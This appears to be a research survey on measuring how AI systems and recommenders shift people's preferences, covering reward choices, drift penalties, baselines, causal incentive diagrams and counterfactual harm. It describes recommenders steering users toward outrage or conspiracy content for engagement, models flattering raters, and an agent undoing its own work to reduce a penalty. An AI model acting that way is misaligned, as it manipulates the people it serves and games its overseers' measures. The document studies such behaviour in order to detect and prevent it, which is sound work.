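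*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) proposes a related goal for recommender systems, keeping people's preferences as close as possible to where they began. It represents preferences as a list of numbers, $p_t$, and rewards the system at each step by $p_t^{\top}p_0$, which measures how well current preferences line up with the initial ones. Always recommending the item nearest to someone's initial tastes works poorly, because their tastes drift towards that item. A random mixture of items can do much better. The goal still has the lock-in problem, because it penalizes the changes in preferences that come with growing up.

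**Real-time reward** evaluates each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. This seems fair, and it is roughly what recommender systems maximise when they learn from clicks. Bob's example shows the problem with it, because the system does best by making him easier to please.

The real-time reward can favor the wrong action even when all the reward functions agree on the best one. Suppose someone always prefers honest feedback to flattery by 1 point, but being flattered once permanently cheers them up, so that everything afterwards is worth 100 points more. Their reward functions before and after the flattery both rank honest feedback higher at every step. But over three steps, honesty gets a real-time reward of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while flattery followed by two rounds of honesty gets 0 + 101 + 101 = 202.

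Concluding from these ratings that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that his ratings can be added across time and that 100 points mean the same to both versions of him. If the original Bob knew how the system would use his ratings, he could protect himself by rating the videos at −1,000, and the converted Bob could respond with +1,000. Carroll and colleagues point out that the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

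*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) raises an objection to the real-time reward that doesn't involve manipulation. Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While she writes, she will care a great deal about having finished a book and very little about the writing. Once she finishes the book, she will stop caring about having finished it. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, so the real-time reward counts against the project, even though nobody would call her irrational for starting it.

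**Final reward** judges everything by the person's final preferences, on the grounds that people often understand an experience better afterwards. But the AI can influence the preferences it will be judged by. Even in a single step, showing Bob the videos is worth 100, because he is a conspiracy theorist when he looks back, while doing nothing is worth 10. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training language models on people's ratings of finished answers is similar, and that this may help explain why the models flatter their raters.

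Hindsight can mislead even when no AI is involved. One of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months to conceive, there is no risk. She knows that if she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and would not swap them for any other, so her final reward favours not waiting.

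The **natural-evolution reward** evaluates each step using the reward functions the person would probably have had at that time if the AI had done nothing. It is meant to allow for ordinary growth without letting the AI choose the preferences used to evaluate it. It fails in Derek's case because without the assistant he would have remained an ambitious non-poet, and that version of him approves of being pushed. It also gives no credit to a tutor or therapist for improving people's judgement beyond what they would have managed alone.

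**Privileged reward.** If one reward function, $\theta^*$, is correct, it makes sense to use it throughout, as Armstrong and Mindermann's measure does when the evaluator presumes a reward. This requires someone to decide which function is correct, and for Bob the regret of showing the videos is 330 or 0 depending on that decision. Even a good choice can have odd results. If Derek's ambition is the privileged reward, the assistant again does best by making him a poet who hates poetry.

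### The same mathematics with a different story

Carroll and colleagues use a second example to test the intuition, which most readers will have, that Bob's original outlook is obviously the right one to use. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge energises her, and from then on she rates nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

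Diana's rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, so always nudging her over three steps has a regret of 330 under her initial reward and 0 under her altered one. But many people would side with the altered Diana. If they are right to do so, and also right to side with the original Bob, then no formula that uses only the states, actions, transitions and rewards can be correct in both cases, because it must treat them alike.

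Carroll and colleagues rate nudging Diana as hard to assess, and note that she may be right to want to be left alone. A clearer case might be a heavy drinker who hates being reminded of clinic appointments but, once sober, is grateful for every reminder. The argument holds if even one pair of stories has the same mathematics but opposite right answers, and it seems very likely that such a pair exists.

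Adding more facts to the model would probably distinguish the two cases, since conspiracy videos mislead people and exercise doesn't. But the evaluator measuring regret would have to decide which extra facts matter, and the distinction would depend on that decision.

### Whose values should count

Philosophers have worked on this problem for longer, mostly from the point of view of someone making a choice about their own future.

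Parfit separates desires that rest on a judgement about what is worthwhile from those that don't. Someone who gives up a desire because they have changed such a judgement can usually ignore the old desire, unless they regard the change as a corruption. His example of corruption is poets who choose worse and worse selections of their own work as they age. The same reasoning applies to future desires. In an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for the man to give equal weight to values he now finds contemptible, and that for ideals of this kind people should give priority to what they now believe.

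This is sensible advice to a person making a decision, but an evaluator must still choose which moment counts as the present. The advice favours the original Bob if applied before the videos, and the conspiracy theorist, who will describe his old outlook as naive, if applied afterwards. Parfit also finds some force in the sceptical reply that it is arrogant to assume one's present values are most likely to be right.

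Pettigrew's solution is to give every self a vote. He treats a person as something like a group, whose members are their past, present and future selves, and has them choose by a weighted average of those selves' utilities. Applied to Bob, let the original outlook have weight $w$ and the altered one $1-w$. Showing the videos throughout is then worth

$$-300w + 300(1-w) = 300 - 600w,$$

while doing nothing is worth 30, because in that future the conspiracy theorist never exists and has no vote. Showing the videos wins whenever $w$ is below 45%. If each of the three steps has an equal vote, $w$ is one third and the videos win by 100 to 30.

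The result depends on the weights, and an AI can add selves who will approve of what it did. The averaging also needs a common scale for the different selves, which is as hard to justify as one for different people. Pettigrew points out that the ranking can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In his example, adopting a child called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, adopting scores 0, because his later selves will come to care a great deal about which she is. He recommends a description detailed enough to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about. That may work in theory, but an evaluator would find it hard to do.

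L. A. Paul doubts that people can know enough to make such calculations. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that people can't properly imagine some experiences, such as becoming a parent, beforehand, so nobody can say in advance what those experiences would be worth. She suggests that people should choose partly on whether they want to discover who they would become. An evaluator with data on thousands of other parents might know more than the person does, but Paul thinks that a choice based on such data would not really be the person's own. Her suggestion also gives an evaluator little guidance. Bob might be curious about the worldview in conspiracy videos, but that wouldn't make the result of watching them good for him.

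All of these approaches address which version of the person should judge. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* and the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann instead considers how the change came about. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones, so an AI that locks Bob into his original outlook could also be at fault. Her provisional test of legitimacy is how far the person directed the change and could have stopped it or altered its course. Someone who suspects there is more to jazz than they can hear, and keeps going to concerts until they love it, passes easily, whereas someone who learns to love jazz in a coercive cult fails.

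This test can separate Bob from Diana if, for example, Diana signed up for the trainer and can switch it off. It works less well for intermediate cases. A person who comes to love jazz because a recommender system kept playing it has neither chosen the change nor been forced into it, and Ammann accepts that self-determination doesn't settle such cases. An evaluator of AI influence will encounter these cases most often. Her test also concerns how a preference changes, which regret leaves out, so it would have to be applied before regret is calculated.

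### Preferences about preferences

Perhaps the person can decide which of their preferences the reward should reflect. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender system should learn people's *meta-preferences*, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a system that changed his taste would help him. A measure that penalises every change the system causes would count this change as harm.

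People also have preferences about how their preferences change. They mostly welcome changes that come from learning or experience and object to changes that someone else engineered. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a system should predict how a recommendation will change someone and ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers beforehand. This seems promising in Bob's case, because he would surely refuse. When calculating regret, the evaluator would use the altered reward only for changes the person had agreed to.

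The main weakness of relying on meta-preferences, which Ashton and Franklin concede, is that a system could change them first and then obtain consent honestly. Pettigrew adds that this can happen without any scheming, since preferences and meta-preferences often change together. The converted Bob probably likes being a conspiracy theorist, so asking what he wants to want gives different answers before and after his conversion. Asking about his preferences at the next level up may have the same problem.

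Pettigrew also questions why higher-order preferences should take priority. Someone who loves reality television but wishes they preferred Virginia Woolf could resolve the conflict by learning to prefer Woolf or by giving up the wish. Either would make their preferences consistent, so consistency is no reason to favour the first. Still, a higher-order preference that someone stated before any contact with an AI is useful evidence, and most people would want an evaluator to take it seriously. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express such a preference, because its reward functions evaluate what happens in the world, not changes from one reward function to another.

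### Telling a change from noise

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows every reward function. In practice, the evaluator would see a person answer the same question one way in March and another way in April, and would have to decide whether the person's preferences had changed.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, such as the number of dependent children and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 of these choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks.

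When asked the same question again, people changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. They changed their answers more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and found that a person's models matched slightly less closely as the time between sessions grew.

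Nobody was trying to persuade these people. If an AI adviser had spoken to them between sessions, an evaluator who treated every changed answer as a changed preference would have wrongly attributed much ordinary wavering to the adviser. A control group would correct for this on average, but it couldn't show whether a particular person had changed their mind or made a slip. The kidney choices were hypothetical and probably unfamiliar, so savers may be more consistent in choices about their own money, or less consistent if they find funds confusing.

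Some of the wavering is hard to dismiss as noise, because many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide to their values, or they may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, which would favor the earlier answers. Their choices alone don't show which happened. Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons, which might well reveal fatigue. This would help less with Bob, because he can give plenty of reasons for his new outlook, but they all came from the videos.

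## Measuring drift from the preferences a person would have had

Evaluators who can't decide which of Bob's two outlooks should count could instead measure how far the AI moved his preferences from where they would have been without it. This seems to avoid choosing a reward function. It also detects the influence of AI systems that make people want whatever they are given, even though such systems have zero regret under the new preferences.

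### Influence relative to inaction

In their 2024 model of changing rewards, Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI can always do nothing, and write $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for the policy of doing nothing at every step. A person's *natural reward evolution* is the way their cognitive state would change under that policy. Chance may affect it, so it is a probability distribution over whole sequences of cognitive states, $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1})$. An AI policy $\pi$ *influences the reward* if it leads to a different distribution:

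$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an *incentive for reward influence* if all of its optimal policies influence the reward. In Bob's case, the real-time reward creates this incentive over three steps but not over two, where doing nothing is better.

Whether a policy influences Bob does not depend on which of his reward functions is correct, or on whether the change is good for him. A tutor who teaches a saver to compare fees changes the saver's beliefs, which are part of the cognitive state, and so influences them just as a misleading advert does. Side effects also count. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happens to change people, this objective creates an incentive for influence, even though the AI gains nothing from the change. (A control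 incentive, by contrast, requires the AI to gain from it.)

This definition is too strict to be a practical measure. Nearly any system that talks to people would count as influencing them, even one that makes someone only 0.1% more likely to take up jazz. Evaluators also need to know the size of the change.

### Predicting what people will come to want

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure this drift. It represents a person's preferences at step $t$ as a vector of numbers, $u_t$, and an item of content as another vector, $x_t$. The item's value to the person is $u_t^{\top}x_t$, which is high when the two vectors point in the same direction. At each step, the recommender shows a *slate* of content and the person picks an item from it.

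A company can record slates and picks but not preferences. To connect preferences to this data, the method assumes a *choice model*, again the Boltzmann model of a fallible person, in which the probability of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate times $e^{\beta x^{\top}u}$.

The researchers then train a neural network on past slates and picks. The network uses a person's history to estimate their next preferences as a probability distribution. The choice model uses this estimate to predict what the person will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until these predictions match the real picks. The network learns how preferences change even though the data contain only slates and picks.

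The researchers simulate a new recommender to forecast its effects before the company exposes anyone to it. The network estimates a user's current preferences, the new recommender produces a slate, and the simulation samples the user's choice from the predicted probabilities. The simulation then adds the slate and the choice to the user's history and repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of what users would come to prefer.

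A forecast that starts today would miss any effect the old recommender has already had on people's preferences. An appendix therefore describes a second network, which uses someone's later choices to estimate what they preferred when they first used the platform. A third network then simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues list a few preference changes that they roughly trust, called *safe shifts*, rather than trying to say which changes are bad. They suggest investigating any recommender whose users end up far from these shifts. The crudest safe shift is no change. Another is the change that would have happened naturally. Ideally, they would define this as how someone's preferences would develop if that person knew about all the available content and had full control over the process. Nobody has data on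 such people, so the researchers instead use the preferences a person would have developed with a recommender that chooses content at random.

They measure the distance from a safe shift as

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the person picked under recommender $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is what they preferred by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what they would have preferred under the safe shift. So $D$ is how much more the person values their picks than they would have valued the same picks under the safe shift.

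Regret and $D$ are both differences between two values, but regret compares two policies under one reward function, while $D$ compares two reward functions on the same behaviour. The saver example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose funds A, B and C would have been worth 10, 7 and 2 to the saver, who buys C after an advert.

| What the advert does | Value of C to the saver now | $D$ | Regret under the natural preferences |
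|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads them about C but leaves their preferences alone | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Puts them off A and B, which are now worth 0 to them | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Gives them a taste for C | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Gives them a passion for C | 100 | 98 | 8 |

$D$ misses the misleading advert because the saver's preferences haven't changed. It also misses the advert that puts them off A and B, even though that advert changes their preferences a great deal, because $D$ covers only the fund they bought. The last two rows show that $D$ depends on comparing the strength of the old and new preferences, which regret under the natural preferences doesn't require.

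$D$ can also be negative, so it isn't a distance in the mathematical sense. This happens when the picks would have suited the person's safe preferences better than they suit their current ones.

To train a recommender that avoids unwanted shifts, Carroll and colleagues subtract $D$ from its engagement score, once for each kind of safe shift. Write $r(u)$ for the value of the picks under preferences $u$, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ for the weights on the two penalties. Then

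$$r(u^{\pi}) - \nu_1\left[r(u^{\pi}) - r(u_0)\right] - \nu_2\left[r(u^{\pi}) - r(u^{\text{nat}})\right] = (1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,r(u^{\pi}) + \nu_1\, r(u_0) + \nu_2\, r(u^{\text{nat}}).$$

The penalised recommender therefore maximises a weighted average of the picks' value under current, initial and natural preferences. (Their pseudocode adds $D$ instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake.)

The recommender can't change what a person would have preferred without it, so the best value it could achieve under those natural preferences is fixed. Raising $r(u^{\text{nat}})$ is therefore the same as lowering the recommender's own regret, with the natural preferences as the presumed reward.

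### The 2022 simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users because they needed to know the true preferences to check the estimates. In the simulation, preferences and content are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. Users start with preferences around 130°. They drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to resemble the current one.

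The researchers also made users' choices more predictable around 80° and especially around 270°, so that a recommender could increase engagement by shifting their preferences there. With random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove them towards 270° instead. An item at 270° has a value of 1 to someone whose preferences have moved there, but −0.77 to someone still at 130° and −0.98 to someone at 80°.

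The user model learned from 10,000 simulated histories of 10 steps each, with a quarter held back for testing. The scores below come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, with exact knowledge of how preferences change, so they don't depend on the user model. Each score is an average over 1,000 runs. "Short-term" recommenders consider only the next pick.

| Value of the picks under | Short-term, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-term, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
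|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Long-term training without a penalty produced the highest engagement, but users picked content that their initial and natural preferences would have valued below zero. Relative to natural preferences, $D$ was 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58, and the penalty reduced it to 0.71. Relative to initial preferences, the penalty reduced $D$ from 7.57 to −0.93, so the penalised recommender's picks suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones.

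Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would surely notice it. The short-term recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less, so a recommender that ignores the future can still cause drift.

A real company would have to use the learned user model, which made the measurements much less accurate. For the unpenalised long-term recommender, the model estimated a score of 2.05 under natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09, and a $D$ of 3.53, when the true value was 8.58. Its estimates still placed the penalised recommender well above the unpenalised one, and a recommender trained with the penalty on the learned model did nearly as well on the true measures as one trained on the users themselves. The method therefore looks more useful for choosing between recommenders than for deciding whether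 one exceeds a legal limit.

The researchers deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and they acknowledge that real preferences depend on much more than expectations about a feed. The experiment shows that the method can detect and reduce drift under favourable conditions, but it gives little evidence of how much drift real recommenders cause.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would limit drift directly instead of trading it off against engagement. They compare a person's expected preference state under the AI's policy with the one expected under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

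$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if the gaps add up to no more than a budget, $\sum_t \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B$, and no single gap exceeds a limit, $\Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}$. The baseline doesn't have to be inaction. One suggestion for an educational system is a human tutor.

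The per-step limit is meant to control how quickly preferences change, but as written it limits the size of the gap between a person's actual preference and the one they would have had. Suppose that someone's preference is a number that would have stayed at 0. One AI moves it by 1 at each of five steps, so the gaps are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Another moves it to 3 at the first step and leaves it there. The gaps add up to 15 in both cases, so both use the same amount of the total budget. But a per-step limit of 3 allows the sudden change and forbids the gradual one. To limit speed, the rule would have to apply to the change in the gap from one step to the next.

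A lasting change also counts against the budget at every step. A permanent gap of 0.1 uses up a budget of 10 after 100 steps, so a single persuasive book recommendation could eventually break the rule.

A more serious problem is that expected states can hide large effects. If a feed moves half its users to +5 and the other half to −5, the average is still 0 and the feed has used none of its budget. Comparing whole distributions, as in the 2024 definition of influence, would show the split.

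Kanwal and Tran don't need to assume a reward to calculate the gap, but they do need to choose $d$, which determines how serious each change is. An unweighted distance treats one unit of musical taste and one unit of willingness to gamble as equally important. The proposal includes other constraints that could help distinguish good influence from bad, though Kanwal and Tran have not tested any of them. Under one of them, an AI may not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences, which would count against a misleading advert but not against an honest tutor.

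### What "without the AI" means

Researchers who study AI side effects have had the same trouble with baselines. They often penalise an AI for changing the world, so they must decide what to compare the world with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers three baselines, each of which has a counterpart for preferences: the state of the world when the AI started, its state if the AI had never acted, and its state if the AI had skipped only its latest action.

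Measuring drift from a person's initial preferences gives an AI a reason to prevent changes that it didn't cause. *Low impact agency* (2023) rejects this baseline because it would make the world stagnate. In Bob's case, it would lock in the preferences he started with.

Comparing people with how they would be if the AI had never acted allows for natural change, but can give the AI a reason to undo its own work. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the AI, and the AI is penalized for departing from that outcome, so it collects its reward and then puts the vase back. Similarly, an AI tutor rewarded when a saver learns to compare fees could then reduce its penalty by confusing the saver again.

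A baseline that skips only the AI's latest action removes this incentive, because the comparison starts from whatever the AI has already done. It also removes the incentive to undo things when the AI should. For example, if an AI opens the front door to go shopping, we want it to close the door behind it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that this baseline can't distinguish desirable from undesirable undoing. It also treats Bob's preferences after his conversion as his natural ones.

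The choice of baseline can determine whether an evaluator finds any influence. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively, and gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on these attitudes.

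An evaluator who only switched the algorithm off might conclude that it had no influence. Gauthier and colleagues think its earlier influence persisted, partly because people kept following the conservative activists it had led them to follow. The people who started on each feed may also differ in other ways, since the algorithm was the default and only 24% were using the chronological feed when the study began. But it seems clear that removing an AI doesn't necessarily show what people would have been like if they had never used it.

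Keeping someone away from the AI from the start isn't a complete solution either. A saver who never uses an AI adviser may still get tips from friends who do, and read articles that an AI wrote. Studies of social media have used several baselines, including a chronological feed, another recommender and no platform at all, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Some systems, such as recommenders, also have no option to do nothing, because they have to show something. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give an example of a system that chooses between news and clickbait. They treat showing news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

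Random recommendations are a doubtful substitute for how preferences would change without a recommender. They stop the recommender from steering people, but don't give people the control that the ideal version requires. Without a recommender, a keen gardener would search for gardening videos and ask friends for more. A random feed might show them very few, and their interest could fade. Measured against that feed, a recommender that simply found what the gardener was looking for would seem to have caused a large drift. A random feed also reflects whatever people have uploaded, so if half of the uploads are designed to cause outrage, half of the supposedly natural feed will be too.

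### The bias toward doing nothing

Any measure that penalises distance from inaction gives inaction a perfect score. One objective in Carroll et al. (2024) maximises the real-time reward but forbids any departure from the natural reward evolution. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. The constraint protects Bob from the videos, but it would also rule out a therapist or a teacher.

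Doing nothing can also be harmful. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it stops acting. Similarly, people's preferences may develop in ways that are bad for them if an AI doesn't intervene. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. If a gambler would have become more addicted without an AI counsellor, helping them to stop counts as drift, and more effective help counts as more drift.

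Lindner and colleagues think that measures of side effects need some notion of value, because changes can be good, bad or neutral. But if evaluators applied this to preferences and penalised only harmful changes, they would have to decide which preferences are better, which is the choice they were hoping to avoid.

### The assumption in the choice model

The 2022 method also makes an assumption about reward earlier, when it infers preferences from people's picks. Carroll and colleagues argue that something like their choice model is almost unavoidable, since learning people's preferences and how they change seems too difficult without it. They tested the effect of errors in this model by using incorrect values of $\beta$ for different preferences. With moderate errors, their method predicted preferences about as well as one given an exact model of how preferences changed. Larger errors made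 the results worse. Errors in the choice model also made the predictions of people's picks worse, so a company could detect some of these errors in ordinary data.

This is reassuring about mistakes in $\beta$, but the test still relied on the assumption that people tend to pick what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about reversed rewards applies here too. If an evaluator reverses every preference and assumes that people tend to pick what they value least, the model's predictions stay the same, but every value changes sign, and so does $D$. The score of the unpenalised long-term recommender, which moved people furthest from their natural preferences, then goes from 8.58 to −8.58 and becomes the best of the four.

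Evaluators could avoid assuming what people want by comparing behaviour instead of preferences, for example by checking whether people who have used the AI choose differently when given the same options. Kanwal and Tran suggest something similar for cases where nobody can observe preferences directly. But evaluators then can't distinguish a saver who buys fund C because an advert misled them from one who has come to prefer it.

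## Causal diagrams of influence and harm

An advert can lead a saver to choose fund C by changing their beliefs or their preferences. A causal diagram shows each route as a separate chain of arrows. Researchers use these diagrams to work out whether an AI gains from changing a person, whether its actions harmed anyone, and whether it acted to bring about a particular result.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

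A *causal influence diagram* has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply it to a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. A simplified version has two routes:

$$\text{posts} \to \text{preferences} \to \text{clicks} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{posts} \to \text{clicks}$$

The posts are the system's *decision*, and the clicks are its *utility*, the quantity summed in its objective. The user's preferences are an ordinary variable between the two.

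Suppose that a user starts out interested in gardening. Gardening posts leave that interest alone, while outrage posts replace it with a taste for outrage. The number of clicks depends on both the posts and the preferences:

| | User interested in gardening | User with a taste for outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening posts | 5 clicks | 1 click |
| Outrage posts | 3 clicks | 8 clicks |

The system gets 5 clicks if it shows gardening posts and 8 if it shows outrage posts, so showing outrage posts is its best policy. To see whether those 8 clicks depend on the change in the user's preferences, we can keep the outrage posts but give the user the preferences they would have had after gardening posts. The clicks then fall from 8 to 3.

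Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* by this kind of substitution. Let $U$ be the AI's utility, $\pi^*$ an optimal policy and $o$ whatever the AI observes before it decides. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the utility it would get if it kept to $\pi^*$ but the variable $X$ took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. The AI has a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

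$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o].$$

Because the definition requires only a difference, an AI can also have a control incentive to keep things as they are. If outrage posts never earned more than 4 clicks, the best policy would be to show gardening posts. The system would still have a control incentive on preferences, because a taste for outrage would reduce its clicks from 5 to 1.

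A diagram can often be analysed without numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. Even with such a chain, there may be no incentive, because the effects along it might cancel out.

The causal chain has to begin at the AI's decision because the AI can't use a variable that its decision doesn't affect. A recommender would get more clicks if it could choose the preferences its users had before they signed up, but it can't. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), which introduced control incentives, criticises an earlier definition for counting such cases.

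The diagram doesn't represent what is good for the user. If an evaluator reverses the values of funds A, B and C, the regret of an advert reverses too, but a system that earns commission on fund C still has a control incentive on the saver's purchase. Control incentives are therefore much easier to establish than regret, since a company usually knows what it trained its system to maximise, but they can't distinguish good influence from bad. A tutor whose objective is the saver's returns can also have a control incentive on the saver's beliefs, because its lessons affect the returns through those beliefs.

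A control incentive also doesn't measure the amount of influence. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show which of two incentives is stronger. We could use the 5 clicks that the recommender loses in the substitution as a measure of strength, but that would measure the change's value to the system, not how far the user's preferences moved. A slight shift in taste could bring the system thousands of clicks. If a complete change of worldview brought it none, the system would have no control incentive, but the definition of influence relative to inaction would still count the effect.

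### Scoring the AI as if preferences stayed put

Changing the recommender's objective can remove its incentive to influence the user's preferences. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. The user's changed preferences then no longer affect the recommender's utility.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop this into a general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Political beliefs might be an example. Their method trains the AI on the effects of its actions along every causal path except those that pass through the delicate part.

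The calculation needs a default action, $\bar a$. The designer first estimates how the user's preferences, $Z$, would develop under the default, and writes the result as $Z_{\bar a}$. Each possible action $a$ then gets the score it would have earned with those preferences:

$$U_{\text{path}}(a) = U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

When there are several steps, the calculation also assumes a policy for the AI's later actions. In the example, with gardening posts as the default, gardening posts score 5 and outrage posts score 3, so the system shows gardening posts. With outrage posts as the default, gardening posts would score 1 and outrage posts 8, so the system would show outrage posts.

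The choice of default therefore matters a lot. Farquhar and colleagues would ideally simulate how preferences develop under a policy the designer trusts. Failing that, they suggest using a rule for how preferences usually evolve, or holding them at a fixed value. If the designer never updates that value, the system keeps serving the user's initial tastes. This is close to using the initial reward, which Carroll and colleagues criticise for locking people into the preferences they started with.

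Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream will have melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the designer treats the person's position as the delicate variable and sets its default value to "on the path", the short path earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one.

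When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short path. They consider this desirable in many cases because the agent is responding to the world as it is. It seems less desirable when the accident changes someone's preferences, since a recommender that accidentally radicalised a person would then serve their new tastes.

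A system with no incentive to change preferences can still change them. Suppose outrage posts earned 6 clicks from a gardener instead of 3. Under the path-specific objective, they would score 6 and gardening posts would score 5, so the system would show outrage posts. The gardener would acquire the same taste for outrage as before, but that change would no longer add to the system's score.

Farquhar and colleagues simulated ten types of user and ten types of article, with users becoming more interested in whatever they were shown. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which shifts their interests whatever the recommender's objective. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method therefore keeps people safe only if their preferences are *stable*, meaning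 that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences might be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures, but they have no proof of this.

The scores are also hard to estimate. Nobody can observe a user who has seen a month of outrage posts but has the preferences of someone who saw a month of gardening posts. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. Designers must also decide which variables are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

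### Harm that averages hide

Control incentives and path-specific objectives are about the AI's reasons for influencing people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use causal models to measure the effects on the people themselves. They start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. For an action $a$ in context $x$ with outcome $y$, the harm is

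$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $U$ is the person's utility, not the AI's, and $\bar a$ is again a default action. For each outcome $y^*$ that the default might have given this same person, the formula counts how much better $y^*$ would have been than the actual outcome. The maximum sets the term to 0 if $y^*$ would have been worse. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the change in expected utility from the default.

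The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. In the table, survival is 1 and death is 0.

| | Survival rate | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Change in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
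| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |

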